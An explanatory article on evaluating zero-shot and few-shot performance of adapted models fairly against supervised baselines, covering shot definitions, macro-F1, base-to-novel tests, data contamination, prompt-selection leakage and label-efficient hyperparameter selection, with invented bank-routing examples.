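# Measuring the zero-shot and few-shot performance of fine-tuned models and comparing it fairly with supervised baselines

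## What zero-shot and few-shot tests measure

Zero-shot and few-shot tests measure how well a machine-learning model performs a task given no labelled examples of that task (zero-shot) or only a handful (few-shot). A labelled example is an input paired with the right answer, usually supplied by a person, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it or an email with the word "spam". For decades a useful classifier needed thousands of such pairs, but people now routinely use large models trained on general text and images to sort documents into categories that nobody trained them to recognise. Researchers usually compare the result of a zero-shot or few-shot test with the score of a model trained on far more labels, though it is hard to make this comparison fair.

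### Pretraining and the ways to adapt a model

The first stage of training, called pretraining, needs no labels made for the task. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and some image models learn to match pictures with their captions. The result is the starting model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turn an input into an output.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that routes customers' messages by what the customer wants. In a smaller version invented for this example, the bank has three desks, for payments, cards and fraud, and each message belongs to one. With no labelled messages, the bank can describe the desks in a prompt and ask a language model to pick one. It has several options if it has a few labelled messages.

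In-context learning is the cheapest way to adapt the model. The bank puts the labelled messages before the new message in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. The weights don't change, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses, so the adaptation lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts a model's weights using labelled examples. The model predicts a desk for a labelled message, and the training program compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so a rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about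 16.8 million in the full matrix. A linear classifier on frozen features takes even less compute to train. The bank runs each message through the unchanged model, takes the list of numbers the model computes for it, and fits one set of weights per desk to those numbers.

These methods can give very different scores from the same labels. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, adapted Google's open model Gemma-2 9B to 23 difficult reasoning tasks. With 30 labelled examples per task, in-context learning averaged 57.1% correct, full fine-tuning 52.8% and LoRA 59.1%. With about 150 examples, in-context learning had not improved (56.6%), while full fine-tuning reached 69.7% and LoRA 70.2%. Gemma-2 9B therefore has no single few-shot score, and the ranking of the methods depends on the number of labelled examples.

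Papers count shots differently. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a shot as one labelled training example per class, so a 16-shot version of the bank's three-class task uses 48 labels, and a 16-shot task with ten classes uses 160. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, counts all the examples in the prompt together, so a 16-shot prompt for the ten-class task holds 16 labels. It also reserves "few-shot" for in-context learning. Because the definitions differ, it is safest to report the total number of labelled examples.

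### Three scores that are easy to confuse

If a bank tests a model it has not adapted, giving it only an instruction, the score depends on the model and the wording of the instruction. If the bank then adapts the model with 48 labelled messages, the new score depends on the model, the adaptation method and those particular messages. Suppose the bank instead fine-tunes the model on 20,000 labelled messages about payments and cards, then tests whether it can identify fraud reports, for which it had no labels. This result is also called zero-shot, which is correct for fraud, but the model has been trained on 20,000 labels from the same inbox, so its score is weak evidence of what the unadapted model could do.

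The difference between a model's zero-shot and few-shot scores measures how the examples affected that model under a particular prompt, and it can be positive or negative. In 2020, few-shot scores were generally higher. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. More recent models are less predictable. In the text-classification experiments of *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score (a measure explained below, with a maximum of 1) of 0.907 with no examples, 0.635 with two and 0.785 with five. Llama 3.1 8B, tested in the same experiments, did very badly without examples but recovered with just one.

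Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested fine-tuned models on types of task left out of their fine-tuning. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve groups by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. For each group they wanted to test, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of a 137-billion-parameter model on all the other groups, with each task phrased as an instruction. These models beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets. At 8 billion parameters and below, though, the same training made models worse at the tasks they had not been trained on.

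That kind of damage still occurs. Iqbal and colleagues tested Nimble-9B, which differs from its starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, only by a LoRA adapter that its vendor trained for choosing among options. On requests to digital assistants, Nimble's stated probabilities matched its accuracy better than the starting model's did, but on financial sentiment Nimble scored 12 points lower than the starting model. Using Nimble's zero-shot score on financial sentiment as an estimate of Qwen3.5-9B's would therefore underrate the starting model.

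The term "zero-shot" has several meanings. In computer vision it traditionally meant recognising kinds of object that were absent from the training labels, and later work extended it to whole datasets the model had no labels from. Wei and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting a dataset as unseen only if the fine-tuning had included no dataset of the same type. Brown and colleagues noted that some writers had also used "zero-shot transfer" for models that received worked examples in the prompt, on the grounds that no weights changed. A zero-shot score is therefore clear only if its author states whether the model had no labels for the target classes, the dataset, or the task.

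### Splits, accuracy and macro-F1

Whoever runs the test has to divide the labelled data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The validation set is used to choose settings, such as how fast the weights change or how many times training passes over the examples. The test set gives the final score and should not be used for training or for choosing settings. If the bank tries twenty settings and keeps the one that does best on the test set, knowledge of the test set leaks into the model, a problem described in *Cross-validation*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn. Validation labels also cost money, and *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) argues that a result that relies on many of them is not few-shot.

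Accuracy is the share of test items the model gets right. It is easy to understand but can mislead when some classes are much larger than others. In this invented example, the bank's test set has 1,000 messages, only 40 of them about fraud, and two models sort them as follows.

| Desk | Messages | Model A: sent there | Model A: correct | Model A: F1 | Model B: sent there | Model B: correct | Model B: F1 |
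|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 600 | 610 | 580 | 0.96 | 575 | 550 | 0.94 |
| Cards | 360 | 390 | 350 | 0.93 | 365 | 330 | 0.91 |
| Fraud | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 60 | 30 | 0.60 |

Model A has the better accuracy, 93% against 91%, and it has never found a single fraud report. The F1 score exposes this. For one class, it combines precision (of the messages sent to the fraud desk, how many belonged there) with recall (of the real fraud reports, how many arrived). Model B has a precision of 30 out of 60 and a recall of 30 out of 40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

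F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (sent there + really there),

or 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so that fraud counts for as much as payments. Model A gets 0.63 and Model B 0.82.

Whether the classes should count equally depends on the bank. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* cautions that classes are often not equally important, in which case macro averaging puts too much weight on a rare class where the model is typically weak. Macro-F1 also depends on class sizes more than its reputation suggests, as Opitz (2024) shows formally in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. If Model B received ten times as many fraud reports and handled each kind of message exactly as before, its accuracy would fall from 91% to 87%, while its macro-F1 would rise from 0.82 to 0.86. Its average recall, which Opitz calls macro recall, would not change.

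A second formula is also called macro F1. It averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Scores from the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric, so macro-F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable.

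### Why labels run short, and what the test is for

Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that fine-tuning a model to perform well typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and that each new task needed a new set. Perez and colleagues add that labelling is expensive and often requires experts.

Rare events are a different problem, since most of the labelling budget goes to examples of something else. If one message in a thousand reports fraud, a clerk has to read about 16,000 messages to find 16 fraud reports. New policies also create an immediate shortage of labels, because when the bank redefines fraud, all its existing labels are based on the old definition.

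A good test helps somebody in this position choose between using the starting model as it is, labelling a few hundred messages, and paying for 20,000 labels. The best choice varies enormously from task to task. Iqbal and colleagues compared Jev, a commercial model that needs no labels, with DeBERTa-v3-large, an openly available pretrained model that they fine-tuned on increasing numbers of labels. DeBERTa overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech, but needed 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. On CLINC150, a similar collection, DeBERTa never clearly got ahead, even with the full training set. The models chose from lists of 3 to 22 options that always included the right one, so these results do not carry over to choosing among all 150 of CLINC150's classes. Spending a few days labelling is probably worthwhile for the hate-speech task, but a team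 with a task like CLINC150 might reasonably skip it.

The overall score can also hide where labeled data improves performance. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested language models on sorting Germans' written reasons for taking part in a survey. A fine-tuned GPT model reached a macro-F1 of 0.87, 16 points above the same model with examples in the prompt. Much of the gain came from answers with no real content. The improvement was also large for six other categories but minor for the rest, so the value of fine-tuning depends on which categories the researcher wants to count.

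### One pair of scores, several claims

Suppose a large model adapted with 16 labels for each of three classes scores 0.78 on the bank's messages, and a smaller model trained on 20,000 labels scores 0.86. One reader might conclude that 48 labels are nearly as good as 20,000, and another that having fewer labels lowered the large model's score by eight points. A third might say that the large model had learned most of this before it was given any labels, and a fourth that the small model merely learned the habits of the bank's annotators.

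All four can point to the same pair of scores because the two models differ in much more than the number of labels. They began from different starting models, and Luo and colleagues found in their image-classification benchmark that this choice mattered more than any other factor. Many sophisticated adaptation methods improved little on plain full fine-tuning. The small model's training data also reflects how common each kind of message is, whereas a 16-shot training set contains every class equally often. Finally, the small model could use its 20,000 labelled examples to learn rules that can't be inferred from the names of the desks. This last advantage may be substantial. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that language models given no labelled examples matched or beat a fine-tuned model on sentiment, but most of them trailed it on genre and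 topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines.

More runs could separate these explanations, which is why the choice of comparison models matters so much. The bank could fine-tune the large model on all 20,000 labels, and the current scores, 0.78 for the large model and 0.86 for the small one, are equally compatible with a result of 0.93 or 0.80. If the large model reaches 0.93, the shortage of labels was lowering its score by 15 points, nearly twice the observed gap. If it reaches only 0.80, the extra labels add two points, and most of the small model's lead must come from something else.

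## Checking that a zero-shot test is zero-shot

Comparing a large model given 48 labels with a supervised baseline given 20,000 makes sense only if the large model has really had just 48. Likewise, a zero-shot score is valid only if the model has had none. Labelled examples can reach a model during pretraining, during a vendor's fine-tuning, or through the person who writes the prompt, and you can't tell from the score whether this has happened.

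### What is new to the model

A zero-shot claim can concern a language as well as classes, a dataset or a task, and each claim rules out different labels.

| New to the model | What earlier training must leave out | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Labelled examples of the test classes, under any name ("stolen card" gives away "fraud") | Compare the lists of training and test classes by meaning as well as spelling |
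| Dataset | Every labelled example from the dataset, including copies inside larger collections | Read the list of training datasets and search the training data for test items |
| Task | Labelled examples from any dataset of the same type | Sort the training datasets by type of task, and search for instructions like the test prompt |
| Language | Labelled examples of the task in the test language, including translations of the test set | List the language of each training dataset, and find out whether the test set is a translation |

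A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, fraud is a new class for the bank's model trained on payments and cards, but the dataset and task are familiar. Whether a task is new is the hardest to establish, because someone has to decide what counts as the same task. Sorting bank messages by desk and sorting requests to a phone assistant by intent are arguably the same task with different class names.

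A dataset can also be new to a model without testing it on a new task. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, and tested it on datasets it had no training labels from. They pointed out that many image datasets exist mainly as benchmarks, and that it is unclear what real task CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of animals and vehicles) measures. A good zero-shot score on such a dataset is better evidence that the model can handle a different kind of picture than that it can take on a new task.

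Calling a test language "unseen" also usually means only that the model had no labelled examples of the task in that language, since a large language model has nearly always read some text in it.

*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compares 38 models on 22 English text-classification datasets. Its strict definition of zero-shot forbids using labelled examples from the benchmark's tasks to train or select a model. Aarab checked the published training data and avoided models whose makers list the test datasets as training data, but concedes that undocumented overlap may remain.

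### Holding classes back

To test a claim about new classes, the tester can hold some classes out of fine-tuning. The idea comes from older research on object recognition, where early zero-shot tests let the model choose only among unseen classes. The generalised zero-shot protocol, which Xian and colleagues helped to establish in 2017, has the model choose among seen and unseen classes together, because in real use the next object could belong to either group.

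The base-to-novel test adapts this idea to models like CLIP. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. To classify a picture of a flower, the tester writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a tulip", and CLIP picks the text whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Because the classes are written as text, the tester can swap in new ones after fine-tuning without adding anything to the model.

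The tester divides a dataset's classes into base and novel classes, fine-tunes the model on a few labelled images of the base classes, and measures accuracy separately on test images of each group. *AttriPrompt* (2025) also describes a cross-dataset version, in which the model trains on a few images per class from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and is then tested on ten other datasets without further training.

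Papers usually combine the accuracy on base classes, a, and the accuracy on novel classes, b, into their harmonic mean:

H = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

H is a weak safeguard against models that forget, although it does catch the extreme case. A model that scores 100 on base classes and 0 on novel ones has an H of 0, where the ordinary average would be 50. In an invented, milder case, fine-tuning raises a model's score on base classes from 70 to 84 and lowers its score on novel classes from 72 to 60, but H only falls from about 71 to 70.

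H before fine-tuning = 2 × 70 × 72 ÷ 142 = 71

H after fine-tuning = 2 × 84 × 60 ÷ 144 = 70

Fine-tuning lowered the score on the novel classes by 12 points and raised it on the base classes by 14, so H barely changed. Someone who sees only H will miss both changes. A team that wants the model for new classes should keep the starting model.

H can rise even when novel accuracy falls. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured-Condensed Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models for Fine-grained Image Recognition*, tested CLIP before and after 16-shot adaptation on 14 datasets of similar classes, such as dog breeds and car models. CoOp, which replaces the words around the class name with trainable numbers, raised base accuracy from 60.1 to 76.3 and lowered novel accuracy from 63.9 to 55.1, while H rose from 61.9 to 64.0.

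Liu and colleagues' own method, SCPT, reached 78.7 on base classes and 64.9 on novel ones, for an H of 71.2. Its H was nine points higher than unadapted CLIP's, but its accuracy on novel classes was only one point higher. If novel accuracy had not changed, the gain on base classes alone would have raised H to 70.5.

The results must therefore include the starting model's accuracy on the novel classes. Unadapted CLIP scored higher on the novel classes than on the base classes (63.9 against 60.1) without labels for either, so the novel classes were presumably easier for it. Comparing the starting and fine-tuned models on the novel classes avoids confusing forgetting with this difference in difficulty, which also affects the gap between the fine-tuned model's base and novel scores.

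H also doesn't measure confusion between the two groups. In most base-to-novel tests, the model chooses only among base classes for a base item and only among novel classes for a novel one. Suppose the bank fine-tunes on payments and cards and holds back fraud and mortgages, and a customer writes that somebody has used her card. The model correctly picks fraud when the only options are fraud and mortgages, but it might well pick cards when all four desks are listed. *OpenworldAUC* (2025) proves that two models can have the same H while one of them mistakes more base items for novel ones. A bank that will run all four desks at once should test with all four on the list, as the generalised protocol does.

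### Most methods built for CLIP lose ground on new classes

In March 2026 Luo and colleagues ran the base-to-novel test on the ten image datasets of their benchmark, FewTrans. About four-fifths of the classes in each dataset were base classes. They drew 600 small tasks per dataset, with at most ten labelled images per class, and adapted CLIP separately for each one. The table gives the average accuracies and H, which is calculated from the two averages.

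| Method | Base classes | Novel classes | Change on novel classes | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 69.1 | 69.3 | – | 69.2 |
| CoOp | 80.1 | 66.8 | −2.5 | 72.8 |
| ProGrad | 80.2 | 67.6 | −1.7 | 73.4 |
| VPT | 80.5 | 67.8 | −1.5 | 73.6 |
| MaPLe | 81.1 | 68.1 | −1.2 | 74.0 |
| KgCoOp | 81.2 | 68.7 | −0.6 | 74.4 |
| CoCoOp | 81.5 | 64.4 | −4.9 | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning, image network only | 82.9 | 70.6 | +1.3 | 76.3 |
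| Fine-tuning, text network only | 83.8 | 71.2 | +1.9 | 77.0 |
| Fine-tuning, both networks | 82.7 | 71.3 | +2.0 | 76.6 |

Luo and colleagues classify the six methods from CoOp to CoCoOp as designed for CLIP. All six score 11 or 12 points above unadapted CLIP on base classes but below it on novel classes. Judged by H, they all still look like improvements. Plain fine-tuning did better than all six on both base and novel classes.

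Some of these differences are small, but most of the losses are probably real on these ten datasets. KgCoOp's is the most doubtful. The 95% margins printed beside the averages are about 1.1 or 1.2 points, which would put only CoOp and CoCoOp clearly below unadapted CLIP, but these margins are probably too wide. They match the average of the ten datasets' separate margins, and the margin for an average over all 6,000 tasks should be about a third as large. Liu and colleagues also found CoOp, CoCoOp and KgCoOp below unadapted CLIP on novel classes.

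Some of the papers that introduced these methods reported better results on novel classes. FewTrans leaves out several easy datasets, and its protocol doesn't tune settings on a large validation set. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

The effect also varies a lot between datasets. On novel types of aircraft, CoOp scored 46.2 against unadapted CLIP's 61.5, but on novel plant diseases it scored 65.0 against 59.2. A team can't tell from the average whether adaptation will raise or lower the score on its own novel classes, so it would do better to hold back some classes and run the test itself.

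### What pretraining had already covered

A "novel" class here is one that wasn't used in fine-tuning. CLIP's pretraining data may well include thousands of captioned pictures of tulips. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) calls it almost certain that these data overlap with common test datasets such as Stanford Cars, and argues that they contain text closely related to most of the labels. The base-to-novel test is still good evidence of how fine-tuning affected classes it had no labels for, but it can't show that CLIP recognises things absent from its pretraining data.

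Copies of the test images would be more damaging, and Radford and colleagues looked for them. They ran a duplicate detector on 35 datasets and compared CLIP's accuracy on each whole dataset with its accuracy on the images that had no near-copy in the pretraining data. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the largest estimated boost to accuracy was 0.6 points, on a bird dataset with 12.1% overlap. A dataset that tests where photographs were taken had 21.5% overlap but gained only 0.2 points, perhaps because the captions of the copied photographs often didn't mention the place. The detector may have missed some copies, since nobody could check its results across 400 million images.

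Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the effect of this similarity more directly. They removed images that closely resembled the test sets from a large web dataset, until the remaining images were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training images are, and retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some benchmarks but stayed high overall. Near-copies therefore explain little of CLIP's performance, although the remaining data still contained many other pictures of the same kinds of object.

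A language model's pretraining text may contain both the questions and the answers for a task. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) distinguishes test-data contamination, where the pretraining data include test items with their answers, from task contamination, where they include any labelled examples of the task. A model with task contamination is not zero-shot on that task, even if its pretraining data include no test items.

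Their main check compares each dataset's release date with the date of each model's training data. They paired 12 language models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, with 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023, for a total of 192 pairs. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 pairs and newer in 56. Models beat the majority baseline, which gives every item the most common label, significantly more often on the older datasets, with and without examples in the prompt.

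To account for the possibility that newer datasets are harder, Li and Flanigan dropped tasks known to be hard for language models. They found no relation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models on it. The 56 newer pairs also contain a disproportionate number of the oldest and weakest models, because those models have the most datasets released after them, but the difference remained when Li and Flanigan compared older and newer datasets within each model. From OpenAI's text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, average performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, which is hard to explain by a general improvement in ability.

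But a release date doesn't guarantee that a dataset is new to the model. The creators of FOMC, a dataset of statements about US monetary policy, tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing it in 2023. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used the data from those trials to update its models.

They also looked for contamination directly, with mixed success:

- They searched the small fine-tuning datasets of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on LLaMA. Vicuna's held 33 examples of RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points above LLaMA on it. But Alpaca gained 24.2 points on another dataset, CREPE, with no examples found, so these gains are shaky evidence. Finding an example settles the matter, while finding none may only mean that the examples are in an unexpected format.
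- They prompted models to write out training examples for each task. GPT-3.5 Turbo could do so for 13 of the 16 datasets. The method needs a model that follows instructions, and it missed sentiment examples that were definitely in Alpaca's data. It is also less useful now, because a strong model can invent a plausible example of almost any familiar task.
- On Spider, a task of turning questions into database queries, they counted answers that matched the original exactly, including table names that the prompt had never mentioned. Such matches are strong evidence, but the method doesn't work for classification, where any model will often produce the right one-word label.

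Only one of the 51 pairs with a newer dataset and no extracted examples improved significantly on the majority baseline. This does not show that zero-shot ability was all contamination, because the open models in the study scored near that baseline on the older datasets too, and every model in it dates from 2023 or earlier.

### A control for difficulty

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) applied the date check to newer models. Its benchmark, TabLens, gives a language model one row of a table and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has diabetes. It includes 24 well-known datasets and eight published after October 2024. The score is ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" row above a randomly chosen "no" row, so random guessing scores 0.5.

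| Model | Well-known datasets | Datasets after October 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no labels | 0.731 | 0.664 | −0.067 |
| Qwen3-14B, no labels | 0.699 | 0.657 | −0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B, no labels | 0.689 | 0.657 | −0.032 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no labels | 0.608 | 0.587 | −0.021 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus, 16 labelled rows | 0.736 | 0.693 | −0.043 |

The last row makes the comparison useful because TabPFN, a specialised model for tables, has little opportunity to memorise public datasets. Its developers pretrain it on synthetic tables. Its score still fell by 0.043, which suggests that the newer datasets are harder. Only GPT-4o-mini's score fell by noticeably more. The table omits a fifth language model, GLM-4.7 Flash, which is recent enough to have trained on the newer datasets.

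Grushina and colleagues conclude that difficulty explains the drop better than memorisation does. Their conclusion is reasonable, but eight datasets are too few to rule out a modest advantage from memorisation. GPT-4o-mini's scores on these datasets range from 0.52 to nearly 1.00, so the standard error of their average is about 0.06, almost as large as the drop.

A separate test found little evidence that the models had memorised the data. The researchers asked the models whether they recognised the well-known datasets, then had them fill in hidden cells in the ones they recognised. The strongest evidence of memorisation came from Adult, a set of US census records, where GPT-4o-mini got 53% of cells right, compared with 38.5% expected by chance.

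Other recent work is less reassuring. As Grushina and colleagues report, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) argue that contamination and familiar formats may inflate language models' apparent ability on tables, and Silvestri and colleagues (2025) found that models may retain knowledge of public datasets when the column names and values stay recognisable. Hiding the names is an imperfect check because it also prevents models from using legitimate knowledge. GPT-4o-mini's score on the well-known datasets fell from 0.728 to 0.625 without column names or a task description, but a model that had memorised nothing would also do worse if the blood glucose column were unlabelled.

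### Labels that enter through the prompt

If the person writing the prompt tests each version on labelled examples, those labels can raise the model's zero-shot score even when its training data is clean.

Changing the wording of the prompts raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by almost five points, with no change to the model's weights. A class name alone is often ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Radford and colleagues found that putting the name into "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Combining 80 different wordings, some of which called the object big or small, added another 3.5. They also tailored prompts to particular datasets, adding "a type of pet" for cats and dogs and "a satellite photo of" for satellite images.

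Radford and colleagues acknowledge the labels behind such choices in the paper's limitations section. They write that they repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while developing CLIP, that these sets often have thousands of examples, and that this is "unrealistic for true zero-shot scenarios". They add that their main collection of 27 test datasets was shaped alongside CLIP. Nobody knows how much of the five points depends on those labels. Anyone could write "a photo of a" without seeing a label, but choosing 80 good wordings that way would be harder.

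The risk of overstating accuracy grows with the number of prompts tried and shrinks with the number of labelled examples. In an invented example, the bank writes 20 prompts, each of which would be right 80% of the time in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 labelled messages. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 points. If the prompts make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will on average score 1.87 standard errors too high, at about 87%. With 10,000 messages, it would score about 80.7%. Real prompts share many of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. Scoring the winning prompt on fresh messages removes the inflation, but the bank has still used 100 labels to choose it.

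It is safest to fix the prompt before anyone looks at labels from the target task, developing it on other datasets if necessary. A tester who has already seen some labels can still report the score using only the class names as prompts, along with how many prompts they tried and how many labels they consulted.

Test labels can also leak in during scoring. Grushina and colleagues replace any ROC-AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that score, reasoning that a user could reverse a backwards ranking, but a user would need the test labels to know that the ranking was backwards. The rule turns a score of 0.45 into 0.55 and leaves nothing below 0.5, so if they used the adjusted scores to test whether the models beat random guessing, the models were almost certain to pass. Three of GPT-4o-mini's eight scores on the newer datasets are between 0.52 and 0.55, which random guessing could easily produce after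 this adjustment.

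## Counting every label behind a few-shot result

A few-shot result can depend on many more labels than the model was trained on. In an invented example, a bank fine-tunes a model on 16 labeled messages for each of three desks, 48 in total. It uses a validation set of 1,000 labeled messages to choose the learning rate (how fast the weights change), then reports a 16-shot result. The model wasn't trained on those 1,000 messages, but without their labels the bank would have had to guess the learning rate.

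### Three settings called few-shot

Perez and colleagues distinguish three settings by the labelled data available besides the few examples:

- In multi-distribution few-shot learning, researchers have labelled data from other tasks and use them to choose a method or its settings.
- In tuned few-shot learning, they train on a few examples of the target task but choose the settings on a large validation set from the same task.
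- In true few-shot learning, they have only the few examples and must base every choice on them.

GPT-3's few-shot results from 2020 count as tuned under this division, because its developers tried prompts with different wordings and numbers of examples to raise validation accuracy.

Perez and colleagues propose comparing a tuned method with supervised learning on the training and validation labels combined. For a 16-shot task with 10 classes, a validation set of 1,000 raises the number of labels from 160 to 1,160, or 116 per class. The supervised baseline should get all 1,160, and whoever trains it can decide how many to hold back for choosing its settings.

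This rule counts validation labels in full because annotators had to produce them, and anyone with 1,000 validation labels could train on most of them instead. It does so even though picking one of 16 settings takes only four bits of information, far less than a model can learn by training on 1,000 examples.

Borrowing settings from another dataset needs no new labels, but the settings may not suit the new task. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) chose settings for popular CLIP adaptation methods on one dataset and then used them on another. Some methods scored up to 21% below a simple linear classifier initialised from CLIP's text descriptions of the classes.

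### Choosing with only the few examples

Cross-validation is the usual way to choose settings without extra labels. It works as follows:

1. Split the labelled examples into K equal groups, or folds.
2. Set one fold aside, train on the others with the setting under test, and measure the loss on the fold set aside.
3. Repeat this for every fold and average the K losses.
4. Do the same for each setting, keep the one with the lowest average, and train on all the examples with it.

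Minimum description length (MDL) changes the second step. The tester orders the folds and predicts each one after training only on the folds before it.

CV = (1/K) × Σ loss on fold k after training on all the other folds

MDL = (1/K) × Σ loss on fold k after training on folds 1 to k − 1

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half and 2.3 when it is one tenth. Accuracy would be too coarse, because with five examples it can take only six values and many settings would tie. The name comes from data compression, because the better a method predicts each label from the earlier ones, the fewer bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs.

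The two methods can disagree. In this invented example, the bank has four labelled messages and two prompts, and records the probability the model assigns to the right desk.

| | No earlier messages | One | Two | Three | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Prompt B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

MDL selects prompt B because its early predictions are better. In cross-validation, the model always predicts from three messages, so this method would probably select prompt A, which is the better choice if the bank will always put several messages in the prompt.

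Perez and colleagues tested both methods on nine language models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters. The task came from LAMA, a collection of facts grouped into 41 relations, such as people and their birthplaces. Each relation had about 12 candidate prompts. They gave the models five examples at a time and averaged the results over all 120 possible orders.

On average, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt. They closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one, which implies a gain of perhaps two or three points over picking at random. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. At every model size, cross-validation also had about a 27% chance of choosing a prompt that lost around 13% in accuracy relative to the average prompt. Neither raising the number of examples to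 40 nor using more computation clearly improved the results.

The shortfall of 5 to 7 points may be somewhat overstated. The best prompt was the one with the highest test accuracy, so part of its lead could be luck on those test questions. But the risk of choosing a worse-than-average prompt doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is the more serious problem for someone with five labels.

Choosing training settings was no easier. ADAPET, a leading few-shot method at the time, fine-tunes a language model on 32 examples, but its developers had tuned it on validation data. Perez and colleagues chose its stopping point and one other training setting from 16 combinations without validation labels, and performance on the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark dropped by 2 to 10% depending on the task. The best combinations averaged 77.2 and a random choice would have averaged 73.9, while those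 chosen by MDL averaged 73.4 and those chosen by cross-validation 73.0.

These scores put ADAPET below two earlier methods, PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8), which it had appeared to beat, so the validation labels could account for all of ADAPET's published lead. The earlier methods aren't necessarily better, because their scores are the published ones and, as Perez and colleagues point out, nobody knows how much validation data went into designing those methods.

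Small samples cause the same trouble in recent image classification. Luo and colleagues note that cross-validation is impossible with one image per class, because there is nothing to split. With five images per class, five-fold cross-validation trains on four of them, and the best settings for four images may not be the best for five.

On a single 1-shot task from EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten classes, accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60% depending on the choice of settings. Across ten such tasks, the best learning rate for the main network varied 25-fold, although some of this variation is probably noise between settings that perform almost equally well.

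### Testing on each example before training on it

Bornschein and colleagues revived an older statistical idea, prequential evaluation, to choose settings for fine-tuning. The procedure is simple:

1. Put the labelled examples in a fixed random order.
2. For one setting, start with a fresh copy of the starting model, have it predict the first example and record the result.
3. Train on that example for the chosen number of steps, then predict the next one, and continue to the end.
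4. Average the recorded results, repeat the run for each setting, and keep the model from the run with the best average.

Each example is used first for testing and then for training, so choosing hyperparameters this way needs no separate validation set. It also takes little compute. Bornschein and colleagues compared three learning rates and five numbers of training passes, which took 15 training runs, one per combination. Five-fold cross-validation would need 75 runs, plus a final one on all the data.

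The prequential average usually underestimates the finished model's accuracy because it includes predictions the model made after seeing only two or three examples. To report accuracy, Bornschein and colleagues held back 100 labelled examples per task. For 11 datasets too small for that, they trained in five random orders and averaged the accuracy on the last ten examples of each order. This saves labels, but those predictions also helped to choose the settings, so the reported accuracy may be slightly too high.

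Prequential selection was compared with choosing a single setting for all 23 reasoning tasks by its test accuracy, which uses 2,300 test labels. With full fine-tuning of Gemma-2 9B, prequential selection scored 69.7% with about 150 examples per task and 52.8% with 30. The setting chosen with test labels scored 68.1% and 53.2% under ordinary training. Both differences are within the margin of error of about two points, so prequential selection did as well without the extra labels.

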